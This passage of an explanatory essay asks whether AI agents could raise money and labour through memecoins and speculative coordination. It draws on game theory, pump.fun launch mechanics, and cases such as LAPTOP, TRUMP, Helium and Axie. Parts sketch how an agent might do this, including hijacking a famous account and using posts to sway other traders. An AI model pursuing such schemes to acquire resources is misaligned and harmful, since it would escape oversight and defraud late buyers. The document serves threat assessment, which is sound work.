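# Could AI agents mobilize people and money quickly through speculation?

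## What is speculative coordination, and why does it work?

Speculative coordination means people acting together because each expects to profit if others join later. Land booms and share bubbles have long worked this way. In the past decade or so, tokens have made this kind of coordination much easier to start. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and almost anyone can issue one.

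An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions with software tools in pursuit of a goal. An agent with a social media account and a supply of its own tokens might get strangers to read its posts, buy the token, or urge their friends to buy it. Conceivably, it might also get them to write software for it, rent a hall, or drive a parcel across a city. These acts require very different amounts of time, effort, or money from the stranger, so evidence that an agent can bring about the less demanding ones is only weak evidence that it can bring about the rest.

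### From attention to work

To hold tokens, an agent needs a wallet, meaning the cryptographic keys that control them. Whoever holds the keys can spend the tokens, and a program can hold keys as easily as a person can. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list several features of cryptocurrencies that matter for AI: nobody can reverse a payment, and nobody has to register or show identification to open an account and move funds. They also name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI and cryptocurrencies, but they consider it an open research problem to determine which of these threats are realistic.

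The most relevant tokens here are memecoins, which are named after a joke, a person or a trend and have no product or income behind the price. They are the main kind of memetic asset, meaning anything tradable whose price depends mostly on how widely an idea spreads. Pepinsky (2025), in *A Political Economy of Shitcoins*, quotes a BBC report on the $Trump memecoin, which Donald Trump launched shortly before taking office and which quickly reached a market capitalization of several billion dollars. Market capitalization is the last price multiplied by the number of tokens. If a billion tokens exist and somebody pays a dollar for one of them, the market capitalization is a billion dollars, though only one dollar has changed hands. How much of that value a holder can turn into money depends on what other buyers have put in.

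An agent that wanted to use a token to get something done would have to get through several stages. People first have to notice the token (attention). Some of them then have to buy it, which pushes up the price and gives the agent's own holdings a paper value. To get spendable money, the agent has to sell some of those holdings or collect fees on the trading. Finally, the money, or the buyers' hope of gain, has to bring people to carry out a particular task (directed work). The agent can stall at any of these stages. Many people who notice a token don't buy it, and many buyers do no work for it.

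Four measures help in comparing cases. Speed is the time between the first post and the arrival of money or effort. Scale is how many people take part and how much they put in. Direction is how closely their actions match what the organizer wanted. Persistence is how long they keep going, especially after the price stops rising. A case can score high on some measures and low on others. If ten thousand people buy in an afternoon, speed and scale are high, but this doesn't show that any of them would do what the agent asked.

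### Guessing what other people will buy

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic explanation of why people would pay for something that produces no income. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores their own taste, and also what most people really find pretty, because the other competitors are doing the same. Everyone ends up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

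Keynes argued that it is foolish to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 in three months. By the same logic, a memecoin buyer can reasonably pay 25 for something worthless if others will pay 30 next week. Keynes used "speculation" to mean forecasting the psychology of the market, and "enterprise" to mean forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life. A memecoin yields nothing, so buying one can only be speculation.

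Speculative coordination can work even when everyone involved understands the risk. Keynes also compared the market to Old Maid and musical chairs, games that people enjoy while knowing that one card is a loser or that the chairs will run out. Many buyers of a token therefore learn nothing new from a warning that it has no value, and are betting that they can sell before the price falls. In the same passage, Keynes argues that a valuation based on mass psychology can change violently because no firm conviction holds it in place.

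The beauty contest doesn't explain how people settle on one token out of thousands. If I am guessing what you guess that I will guess, the reasoning never ends. The economist Thomas Schelling found that in practice people solve this with a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to choose it (*The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling, 1980, first published in 1960). He tested this with small puzzles. When asked to name any positive number, people offered 3, 7, 13, 100 and so on. When asked to name the same number as everybody else, they chose 1 far more often than any other. In another test, players had to meet somewhere on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

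Schelling applied the idea to investment in stock or land that everyone expects everyone else to be buying, and suggested that gold's role as money may be the greatest example. In a footnote, he quotes Keynes's beauty contest and says that it deals with the same problem but proposes a quite different solution. Schelling's players stop once they find a clue they can all see, while Keynes's competitors keep trying to guess what others will guess about each other's guesses.

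Schelling's example of a riot is even closer to speculative coordination. Members of a mob have to act together, because anyone who acts alone gets arrested, and the police can remove their leaders. An "incident" can replace a leader because everybody sees it and takes it as the signal to act. By the same logic, an agent that launches a token doesn't need to command anyone, since its post may be enough to serve as the signal.

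What counts as obvious depends on time and place. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview, Steelman asked about Schelling's best-known puzzle, in which two strangers must meet in New York without having agreed on a spot. In the 1950s, a large share of the Yale students who answered chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, where they were used to meeting their dates off the train. Later students almost never gave that answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge what looks obvious to people now, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to groups in Amsterdam and Nottingham. More than 20 models answered them. When the task was to coordinate, a main group of seven models did about as well as the Amsterdam group and clearly worse than the Nottingham group, mostly where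 the natural choice depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help, but a one-line instruction to choose whatever was most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to human performance or above it. The weakness therefore looks simple to fix, although choosing from a short list is much easier than inventing a symbol that a crowd will adopt.

A focal point also has to be what economists call common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A thousand people can each learn about a token from a private message without learning that the others have heard. From a public post with a visible count of likes, or from a price chart, they can learn both about the token and that others know about it. The chart may be the better signal, because each jump in it is proof that somebody has already paid.

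### A game with two outcomes

A small example shows how much hangs on these expectations. A hundred people each have the chance to pay 10 to join a venture. If at least 40 join, everyone who joined receives 30. If fewer do, the joiners lose their money. For any one person the result looks like this:

| | At least 39 others join | Fewer than 39 others join |
|---|---|---|
| Join | gain 20 | lose 10 |
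| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that at least 39 others join, joining brings in 30 with probability *p* and always costs 10. It is therefore worthwhile only if 30*p* is greater than 10, or *p* is greater than one third. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing their choice alone. Either all hundred join and each gains 20, or nobody joins, because a lone joiner would lose 10. Nothing about the venture itself determines which of these happens.

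Small shifts in belief can decide whether a group joins. Suppose you think each of the other 99 people has a 35% chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that at least 39 of them join is then about one in five, so staying out is the better choice. If you raise the 35% to 40%, the chance is nearly three in five, and joining is better. Everyone else is making the same calculation, so a modest public signal can tip the whole group. A crowd that ignored a token on Monday can rush to buy it on Tuesday, although no fact about the token has changed.

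If all hundred people in this game join, they pay in 1,000 and take out 3,000, so the venture must produce the other 2,000 by making something useful. A memecoin makes nothing, so its early holders can profit only from what later buyers pay. Suppose the first 40 buyers each pay 10 to whoever issued the token. For each of them to get 30, another 120 people must buy at 10. Those 120 need 360 more buyers to get the same return, and the eleventh round would need about 2.4 million. Whenever the growth stops, the buyers in the last round, who are roughly two thirds of everyone who ever bought, lose their stake. Real token prices move continuously and people sell at different times, so the losses spread less neatly, but holders' profits still come only from later buyers.

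Members of the venture have a reason to recruit only until the fortieth person joins, because further members don't benefit them. A token holder gains from every later buyer, and so has a reason to keep recruiting until they sell. *Theorizing the 2017 blockchain ICO bubble as a network scam* (Swartz, 2022) describes a similar pattern in the boom in initial coin offerings, in which projects sold new tokens to the public. It describes a collective activity spread across a network, rather than the usual picture of a scam as one con artist and one mark. This is attractive for an AI agent because each buyer who wants the price to rise becomes an unpaid promoter, so the agent does not have to persuade everybody itself.

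### Why holders promote more than they work

Promotion takes little effort, unlike most useful work. Someone who holds 0.01% of a token with a market capitalization of $10 million has a stake of $1,000. If this person spends a week building a tool that makes the token more popular and raises its value by 1%, the holders together gain $100,000 on paper. The builder gains only $10 of that, and the rest goes to people who did nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

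If a holder owns a share *s* of a token worth *V*, and their work raises that value by a fraction *g*, they gain *s* × *g* × *V*. The work is profitable only if this gain exceeds its cost. With the numbers above, a task that takes $200 worth of time is profitable only for someone who holds at least 0.2% of the token, a stake of $20,000. Small holders may well promote the token even though they gain almost no money from it, because a post takes a few seconds and many people enjoy talking up what they own. Some may do more out of devotion, boredom or a wish for status, but the token's price does not explain that extra work.

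Someone who holds 5% of the same token, by contrast, gains $5,000 from a 1% rise. That is enough to justify real effort, or to offer a $1,000 bounty (a public offer to pay whoever completes a stated task) and still profit. An agent that issued a token and kept a large share would be in this position. However, its gain would be only on paper until it sold, and heavy selling pushes the price down.

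A wage avoids the free-rider problem completely. The worker receives the agreed sum whether or not the token rises. The payer chooses the task and can refuse to pay for a bad job, which directs the work far better than a rising price does. But the payer must have spendable money before the work starts and keep finding more for as long as it continues.

Another arrangement is a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge too, as on crowdfunding sites. In the venture of a hundred people, the organizer would refund everyone if fewer than 40 joined, so the possible loss of 10 would become zero. Joining would then make sense at almost any *p*, and the only downside would be having the money tied up for a while. The organizer also has to state beforehand what the money is for. But the pledge doesn't attract speculators the way the token does, since a backer gets nothing extra when the thousandth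 person signs up.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested how much the refund matters when the participants are language models. They ran seven models through three simulated games, five times each, using copies of a single model for all the participants in a run. In the crowdfunding game, 15 investors could each pledge one unit, the project needed 14 units, and everyone got a refund if it failed. The project succeeded in 77% of runs. In the bank-run game, 15 depositors chose whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if most of them stayed, and the bank failed in 77% of runs. In the third game, lenders chose whether to renew a loan, and 83% of runs failed. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effects of hesitation, since a slow backer doesn't shrink the crowdfunding pool, but each depositor who withdraws weakens the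 bank for the rest.

A falling token is much more like the bank than the crowdfunding page. Each seller lowers the price for those who stay, which gives them a reason to sell too. Tokens should therefore do worst on persistence. The same experiments found a partial remedy. When Fu and colleagues let depositors form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. Commitments helped mainly when many participants made them before the rush began.

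### Can algorithms coordinate without talking?

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, asked whether simple learning programs would end up acting together without reasoning about one another. The programs play traders in a speculative attack, such as a bet against a currency whose exchange rate a government is trying to hold. Two traders decide at the same moment whether to attack. A trader who stays out earns nothing. Attacking costs 18, and a successful attack brings in an amount θ, which is larger when the currency is weaker. When θ is between 0 and 100, the attack succeeds only if both traders join it.

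This is the same venture with two players. A trader who thinks the other will attack with probability *q* expects to make *q*θ − 18 from attacking. If the trader has no idea what the other will do and puts *q* at one half, attacking breaks even at θ = 36. Game theorists call this the risk-dominant threshold.

Yang's traders used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally tries one at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the result, by 1% of the gap in the main runs. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the game, and formed no beliefs about each other's beliefs. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Each session ended when the pair's preferred actions had stayed the same for 10,000 rounds or when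 it reached a time limit.

When θ was fixed, the pairs of programs behaved as if they had worked out the threshold. They rarely settled on attacking together when θ was below 36, and almost always did when it was well above 36. In a comparable experiment that Yang cites, pairs of human subjects reached the risky joint action only about 12% of the time. When θ varied and the programs got only very noisy hints about it, they again attacked more readily than human subjects had.

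The finding depends on how the programs learn. When they learned ten times as fast, the threshold rose to about 40. When they stopped experimenting almost immediately, they rarely attacked, because they soon learned that staying out was safe and tried little else.

Yang also reports that the programs coordinate on irrelevant news, but the evidence is mixed. Some programs learned odd rules from private random numbers unrelated to θ, such as attacking when the number was low. When the random number was public, the programs attacked regardless of its value. Yang counts this as coordination on noise, but a trader who attacks at every value of a signal is ignoring it. Attacking every time is also profitable if the other trader does the same, because θ averages 50 and an attack costs 18.

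Yang's traders do show that two programs can learn to take the same gamble without communicating, because each finds it profitable. They show much less about language-model agents. A Q-learner is a small table of numbers that needs thousands of rounds of practice, while a language model starts with extensive knowledge of markets and people and can read what others write. Yang's traders also didn't have to persuade anyone, which is most of what an agent with a token would be doing.

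Experiments with language models have had more varied results. The depositors in the bank-run game mostly took the action that protected them individually, the opposite of what Yang's traders did. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues had groups of six agents forecast the price of an asset whose dividends justified a price of 60, in a market where high forecasts raised the price. Across 15 models, some groups settled at 60 and others produced bubbles that reached more than five times that price. The more advanced models tended to stay near 60 when grouped with their own kind. When placed among trend-followers, they began to follow the trend too, and could earn more by doing so. This is speculation in Keynes's sense, and the models did it without being told to, even though the asset had a calculable value for its price to return to, which a memecoin lacks.

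Researchers have not settled whether such agents follow the crowd more than people do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a simulated market of up to 1,000 agents in which spreading optimism produced bubbles. It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. None of the studies in the survey records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. One experiment it describes comes close to the case of an agent with an account and a wallet. In it, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The program learned to use the posts to sway another trading program, and raised its own profit by about 50% by doing so.

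## How much money can a token raise, how fast, and who can spend it?

Creating a token takes minutes and costs a few dollars at most. Getting spendable money out of it is much harder, and its quoted price is a poor guide to how much money is available. Most new memecoins trade against a liquidity pool, a reserve of tokens and money controlled by a program on the blockchain. Buyers put money in and take tokens out, and sellers do the reverse. The program always offers a price, so nobody has to find a trading partner.

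### What a seller gets from a pool

Many pools set the price with the constant-product formula. If a pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, every trade has to leave *x* × *y* the same (fees aside), and the price of a token is *y* ÷ *x*.

Suppose a token has a supply of one billion, and its pool starts with 100 million tokens and $50,000, so the price is $0.0005. Somebody spends $50,000 on the token. The dollars in the pool double, so the tokens in it must halve, and the buyer leaves with 50 million. Then an insider who has held 100 million tokens from the start sells them all.

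| | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price | Market capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 million | $50,000 | $0.0005 | $500,000 |
| After the purchase | 50 million | $100,000 | $0.002 | $2 million |
| After the insider sells | 150 million | $33,300 | $0.00022 | $222,000 |

The purchase put $50,000 into the pool and added $1.5 million to the market capitalization. The insider's tokens were then worth $200,000 on paper, but selling them would bring in only about $66,700, because each token sold lowers the price of the next one.

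Someone who sells *a* tokens into a pool holding *x* tokens gets *x* ÷ (*x* + *a*) of their paper value. The insider sold 100 million tokens into a pool of 50 million and got a third. A small holder selling one million at the same moment would have got 98%. The quoted price is therefore close to what small holders would get per token, but far more than the largest holder, often the issuer, would get by selling everything at once.

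An issuer can get more money out by selling gradually, because new purchases refill the pool. But it can never take out more than the pool's starting money plus what buyers have paid in. If the issuer supplied the first $50,000 itself, only the buyer's $50,000 is new money.

### Launching on pump.fun

Pump.fun is the dominant launch platform on Solana, a blockchain whose own currency, SOL, traded at around $100 in late October 2026. An issuer who uses Pump.fun doesn't have to supply that first $50,000. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes how a launch works. The platform creates one billion tokens and offers about 793 million of them along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more. The curve is a constant-product pool that starts as if it held 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, although nobody has paid in anything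 yet.

Once buyers have put in 85 real SOL, the curve's total is 115, and the price has risen by a factor of (115 ÷ 30)², or almost 15. The token then "graduates", meaning the platform moves the 85 SOL and the remaining 207 million tokens into an ordinary pool on its own exchange, where trading is open. In September 2025, a token at this point had a market capitalization of about $69,000, but only about a fifth of that was buyers' money. At $100 per SOL, the 85 SOL would be worth $8,500.

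The creator can't spend the 85 SOL, which stays in the pool, but can buy tokens cheaply at launch and sell them later. By the formula, a creator who spends 2 SOL before anyone else gets about 67 million tokens. Just before graduation, those tokens would sell for about 22 SOL, a profit of roughly $2,000. Just after graduation, they would sell for about 21 SOL. The starting price is the same, but the pretend money is gone, so the sale lowers the price more. Marino and colleagues say this change gives creators a reason to sell before graduation. They also document systematic pump and dumps, in which creators push up the price and then sell to late buyers.

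Creators also earn trading fees. According to Pump.fun's fee table, each trade before graduation carries a 1.25% fee, including 0.30% for the creator. After graduation, the creator's share rises to 0.95% for tokens with a market capitalization between 420 and 1,470 SOL, then falls in steps to 0.05% for the largest. Creators can spend this money at once, and collecting it doesn't push the price down. To pay for a $1,000 bounty, a creator would need about $105,000 of trading at the 0.95% rate, or $333,000 at 0.30%. Every trade incurs the fee, so a small group that trades often can produce more fees than a large one that buys and holds. Creators gain no net fees by trading with themselves, because the total fee is always larger than their share.

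### LAPTOP: $144 billion on a pool of $48,000

Hunter Biden, son of former US president Joe Biden, launched a memecoin called LAPTOP on September 9, 2026. Gizmodo, citing CoinDesk, reported that within two minutes the price implied a fully diluted valuation of nearly $144 billion, while its liquidity pool held about $48,000. That valuation is the price multiplied by the whole supply, including tokens that nobody can sell yet. The Block's *Hunter Biden's LAPTOP airdrops briefly worth over $1 million each* (2026) gives a peak market capitalization of about $110 billion and a price above $300. The reported peaks differ partly because the price moved so fast.

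LAPTOP had a supply of one billion tokens, so $144 billion means $144 per token. If the pool followed the simple formula, it would have held only about 333 tokens at that price. Biden had let each subscriber to his newsletter claim 4,276 free tokens, worth about $616,000 on paper at $144 each. Selling them into that pool would have brought in about $44,500, almost all the pool's money, and cut the price to about 75 cents. The second subscriber to sell would have received less than $2,000.

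More money arrived later. The Block found that hours after the crash, when the price was around $2, a subscriber could still sell the free tokens for about $8,000. The founders had kept 30% of the supply, worth more than $40 billion at the peak, but they couldn't sell any of it because they had locked it for six months.

LAPTOP's team blamed the crash on too little money in the pool and on sniper bots, programs that buy new tokens within seconds of launch. The Block's *Hunter Biden's LAPTOP team cites sniper bots, thin liquidity for 99% crash* (2026) reports that the pool opened at $0.05 per token and that the price was $0.84 by just after midnight. The analytics firm Bubblemaps calculated that about 80% of traders had lost money. Two lost between $100,000 and $1 million, about 100 lost between $10,000 and $100,000, and about 700 lost between $1,000 and $10,000. Together, these roughly 800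 traders therefore lost between $1.9 million and $19 million, a much better guide than $144 billion to how much money the launch moved.

Hunter Biden had a famous name, a mailing list and national press coverage, but people with none of these also profited from the attention. At least 14 copycat LAPTOP tokens appeared within an hour of the first news report, and their combined trading volume was $6.9 million, according to The Defiant's *Hunter Biden Confirms LAPTOP Memecoin Launch On Sept. 9*. At a creator's fee of 0.30%, that volume would earn the copycats about $21,000 in total. An agent without a following could also launch a token that takes advantage of attention somebody else has attracted.

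### Sums that somebody could spend

Of these cases, ConstitutionDAO had the least reputation behind it. In November 2021, a loose group of cryptocurrency enthusiasts set out to buy an original printed copy of the US Constitution at a Sotheby's auction. In about a week, some 17,000 people sent them roughly $47 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The organizers kept it in a wallet that needed several of their signatures. With those signatures they could spend all of it, but they had promised to use it only for that purchase. Another bidder won with $43.2 million, and the organizers offered refunds, although transaction fees took much of what small donors could get back.

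The group had no track record, but its organizers were identifiable, and the auction had a set date and was for a document people already knew. Contributors received tokens called PEOPLE, which gave them a say in the project but no ownership of the document. Most of the speculation in PEOPLE came after the auction, so the case is stronger evidence of how fast refundable pledges can raise money than of what people will pay for a token they hope to resell.

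Pump.fun itself raised the fastest of the large sums, about $600 million in 12 minutes in July 2025, by selling its own token, PUMP. It sold the tokens at a fixed price of $0.004 without going through a pool, so it could spend the money itself. The 12 minutes cover only the payments. Pump.fun had announced the sale days earlier and had been running a profitable business for a year and a half. It estimated that it had collected about $1 billion in trading fees since January 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek reported some time after the sale. In late October 2026, PUMP traded at $0.0042, slightly above the sale price but 52% below its peak, according to *Pump.fun (PUMP) Fell 25% in Two Weeks, Nearly 3 Times Solana's Drop* (Daodu, 2026).

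Headline figures for such sales can also include money that the seller never keeps. When the blockchain project MegaETH sold tokens in October 2025, more than 53,000 bidders committed $1.39 billion in 72 hours (Armani 2025, *Dune Digest 034*). The project had capped the sale at $49.9 million, so it could keep less than 4% of the money committed.

The TRUMP memecoin, which drew on Donald Trump's fame, launched in January 2025 and rose from a few cents to $14 in less than six hours, with $3 billion in trading, CoinDesk (2025) reported. Trading volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of what the issuers received. Companies tied to Trump kept 80% of the supply, which they could sell only in stages over three years. The Financial Times estimated in March 2025 that the issuers had still taken in at least $350 million, about nine tenths of it from selling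 tokens from the other 20% and the rest from fees. By September 2026 the whole supply was worth about $2 billion at the market price, or $2 per token, according to The Defiant's *Hunter Biden's LAPTOP Falls 99% In Three Hours To TRUMP's Valuation*.

In the first hours of trading, many people bought TRUMP without knowing whether it was genuine or whether somebody had hacked Trump's accounts, and CoinDesk could not confirm that it was genuine. Whoever controls a famous account, even briefly, might therefore get much of the response that its owner would. An AI agent using this route is more worrying than one building a reputation from nothing, but the route depends on the agent's skill at hacking or impersonation, and the owner can usually expose the fraud within hours.

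### What happens to an ordinary launch

Most creators are not famous and raise almost nothing. Success is usually measured by the share of launches that graduate. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025) found that this share stayed below 2% in the last quarter of 2024. Marino and colleagues counted 4,338 graduations among 655,770 tokens launched in September 2025, or about 0.66%. By early June 2026, the share had fallen to a weekly average of 0.26%, according to The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months, dragging Solana fees lower* (2026).

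The widely repeated claim that only 0.198% of Pump.fun tokens graduated within 24 hours is unreliable. Arati Uday Kamat published it in July 2026 after analyzing 832,941 launches, and news sites and exchange blogs copied it in many languages. Kamat withdrew it in September and explained why in an October article, *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (2026). The program that collected the data followed most tokens closely for only the first few minutes. If it had not detected a graduation, it recorded a "timeout", which readers took to mean failure. Some of those tokens may have graduated later, while the program was tracking newer ones. The retitled paper, *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), concludes that a timeout does not establish that a token failed to graduate. The true share was therefore probably higher than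 0.198%, though The Block's figure for June suggests that graduation was still very rare at the time.

The graduation rate then jumped to 6.7% on one day in late July 2026, after pump.fun introduced a feature called BOOST. The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026) explains that about a fifth of the money moved at graduation used to be locked permanently in the new pool. Under BOOST, the platform spends that money buying the token during the first five minutes of open trading, then destroys the tokens it buys. These purchases happen only after graduation, so they can't directly help a token graduate. The rule change instead produced speculative coordination, because traders bid more aggressively before graduation when they know a large buyer is coming.

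Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches and 5,862 graduations over 88 hours in late September 2026, or about 2.9 graduations per 100 launches. Among launches with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL (about $100) in their curve, and only 7.7% reached 20 SOL. Most launches with incomplete records had no recorded buyer, so these percentages overstate how much launches raised overall.

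A program can launch tokens all day, but launching more tokens does not create more buyers. Gafarov found that the tokens of serial creators, wallets that launch repeatedly, reached 20 SOL far less often than the average token. If all launches had the same independent chance, 100 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one graduation at the September rate, and 23% at the June rate. A serial creator's chances are probably lower.

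Trading in a token also rarely lasts. Crawford (2026), in *Pump.fun Memecoins See 68% Die on Launch Day, Study Finds*, reports on a CoinGecko study of 18.67 million pump.fun tokens. About 69% last traded on the day they launched, and another 12% the next day.

### A smaller market in 2026

The money available to new tokens has shrunk since the boom. Crawford puts the total market capitalization of memecoins at $30–38 billion in June 2026, down from a peak of $150 billion in 2024. Pump.fun's revenue averaged $800,000 per day that month, down from $4.8 million six months earlier. Revenue later recovered, and the week ending October 4 was pump.fun's best since September 2025, but trading then cooled again. EconoTimes' *Major Meme Markets Post $118 Million in Nov. 28 Volume, Up 15.5%* (2026) put one day's trading in a group of major memecoin markets at about $118 million. The TRUMP token alone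 had drawn 25 times as much in its first hours.

Traders have also become angrier. On October 22, 2026, an influencer known as Kimchi launched a token on pump.fun, and the platform's co-founder shared the announcement. The token's fully diluted value reached $15.1 million in under an hour and had fallen to $170,000 a little over three hours later, according to price data in *Pump Fun offers $2.5M prize as traders boycott its missing airdrop* (Lyon, 2026). The episode helped fuel a boycott of pump.fun that spread over the next few days. The boycotters had other grievances, including a token giveaway that the company had hinted at more than a year earlier and still not carried out. An organizer whose supporters lose money this way may find it harder to gather another crowd, although people kept buying new tokens throughout 2026.

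### Who ends up with the money

Gafarov also measured who gained and lost by looking for groups of wallets that repeatedly bought the same tokens within moments of each other, or that shared a source of funds. Wallets in these groups bought earlier than other buyers of the same token and took out more cash than a comparison set of similarly active wallets. Late buyers lost money overall. The platform and the creator collected fees from everyone. Wallets that act together don't necessarily have the same owner, and Gafarov does not accuse any group of manipulation.

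Copying the winners doesn't work either. Gafarov simulated an outsider who bought as soon as a known group appeared in a token, using 32 combinations of reaction speed, selling rule and trading cost. The outsider lost money in all 32 and did no better than one who bought at random. An AI agent trying to raise money by trading other people's tokens would face the same problem unless it could react faster than the wallets that already buy within seconds.

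In *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (2026), Gafarov gave the simulated trader hindsight. The trader started with one SOL, knew which teams of creators would do well, and used the best selling point for each team. In all eight periods that had a suitable team, the account ended above one SOL, in one case above 11. But unsold tokens made up between 17% and 94% of the balance, and in three of the eight periods the trader finished with no more cash than at the start.

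## When has speculation produced human work as well as trading?

Speculation has sometimes led large numbers of people to buy machines, install equipment or work long days at a screen. In the biggest cases, a project paid each person in new tokens for each unit of work. This avoids the free-rider problem of relying on people to work to raise the price of a token they already hold. The project needed little money of its own, because the workers got money by selling their tokens to speculators.

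### Mining, radio hotspots and a video game

Bitcoin mining is the oldest case. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, started the network in January 2009. Miners run computers that guess numbers until one, when scrambled together with a batch of recent transactions, gives a result below a set target. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check the answer in a fraction of a second. The first miner to succeed receives transaction fees and new bitcoins, originally 50 and 3.125 since April 2024. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines have joined.

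Nobody knows how many people mine Bitcoin, because miners don't have to register and many pool their machines. Their numbers grew slowly at first. Bitcoin had no market price for most of its first year, and the early miners were hobbyists with home computers. As the price rose, companies designed special chips and filled warehouses with them wherever electricity was cheap. Nobody directed these companies, since Nakamoto had written the task into the software and left the project by 2011. Mining has also survived large price falls. Between November 2021 and November 2022, Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value, but the network's computing power grew by roughly half. Many miners had already paid for their machines, which have almost no other use.

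Helium used the same kind of payment to build a radio network. Its hotspots are small radio stations that people install at home to relay short messages from devices such as tracking collars for dogs. *Techno-Economic Assessment in Communications* (2023) explains that the owner buys the hotspot, connects it to the internet and demonstrates that it provides coverage. Owners earn tokens for that coverage, for carrying data and for helping to validate the network's records. *Are you a DePIN?* (2025) treats Helium as an uncontroversial example of a "decentralized physical infrastructure network", in which many separate owners run equipment in return for tokens. It notes that Bitcoin's miners are also physical, decentralized and paid in tokens.

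The network grew very quickly in 2021. The counts below come from *Helium Network Reaches Major Milestone* (Mong, 2021), a post on Helium's own blog; Ubidots (2022), which sells software for connected devices; a press release from the LoRa Alliance (2021), an industry group for this type of radio; and the investment researchers ByteTree (2025).

| Date | Helium hotspots | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 150 | Mong |
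| January 2021 | 14,797 | Ubidots |
| July 2021 | 100,000 | Mong |
| September 2021 | over 175,000 | LoRa Alliance |
| 2022 | 877,577 | Ubidots |
| December 2025 | about 236,000 active | ByteTree |

Some people owned several hotspots, so there were fewer participants than hotspots. Buyers were waiting for more than 500,000 hotspots in September 2021, so growth might have been even faster if factories had kept up with demand.

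Hotspot installations rose and fell with the token's price. The token peaked at $54.88 on November 12, 2021, according to the data site DefiLlama's *Helium (HNT)* page. Fortune (2022) found that installations peaked the same month, at over 90,000. By late September 2022, the token had lost more than 90% of its value, and people had installed only about 15,000 hotspots so far that month. Fortune also found that device traffic had brought in only about $1,150 over the previous 30 days, or about an eighth of a cent for each of the nearly 900,000 hotspots.

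Helium could check that a hotspot was providing coverage, but it paid for that coverage whether or not anyone nearby needed it. Ubidots reported that about 40% of hotspots had not yet exchanged any data with a device. Checks on coverage and usage in such networks can also be weak. In a case study of one decentralized wireless network, *Trust or Bust* (2025) showed that people providing coverage could more than triple their profits by cheating, with minimal effort.

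Helium still exists, but it now earns most of its money by carrying mobile phone traffic. The original device network brought in $22,100 of Helium's $3.9 million revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Blockworks (2026). Blockworks' next quarterly report (2026) found that about 2.88 million people a day used the mobile network in the second quarter. The token was down to around $0.50 by the middle of the year. The speculation eventually helped pay for something useful, but Helium had also raised nearly $365 million from investors and token sales, and it had a company behind it that changed the plan when the first one failed.

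Axie Infinity, a game from the Vietnamese studio Sky Mavis, paid players in a token called SLP for winning battles with cartoon creatures. The game had tens of thousands of daily players in the spring of 2021, about a million in August and about 2.7 million at its peak that November. Around 40% were in the Philippines, where many people had lost work in the pandemic. A new player needed three creatures, which together could cost hundreds of dollars, so owners known as managers lent them out for a share of the winnings. Sky Mavis set the game's rules, and many managers set daily quotas for their players.

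For a few months, many Filipino players earned more than the local minimum wage. But SLP was mainly used to breed new creatures, which were mostly bought by new players. Once growth slowed, players were selling far more SLP than buyers wanted. The price fell from over 30 cents in July 2021 to around a cent in early 2022. A player who won 100 SLP a day would have gone from earning $30 to $1, before the manager's cut. Most players left within a year or so, and a theft of more than $600 million from the game's blockchain in March 2022 added to its problems. Unlike Helium's owners, the players left behind no equipment that others could use. In another Fortune article (2022), the investor Liron Shapira, a critic of both projects, compared Helium's troubles with Axie's collapse and said that "unsophisticated end users turned investors" had paid for them.

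Miners, hotspot owners and Axie players all did uniform work that software could check, and each project paid them automatically under fixed rules. Nobody had to interview them, explain the job or judge the results, so a small organization could employ a million people it had never met. However, this design only works for tasks that can be defined completely in advance. An AI agent might use it to get many people to run the same machine or collect the same kind of data. It would be of little use for negotiating a lease or repairing a laboratory instrument, because each job is different and a person has to judge whether it went well.

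Unlike ordinary employees, workers in all three cases also took the risk of paying for electricity, hotspots or creatures before they knew what the tokens they earned would sell for. Miners kept going through the slump because a machine they already owned could still earn more than its electricity cost, but an Axie player whose pay fell to a dollar a day could just stop.

### GameStop: a huge crowd that mostly bought

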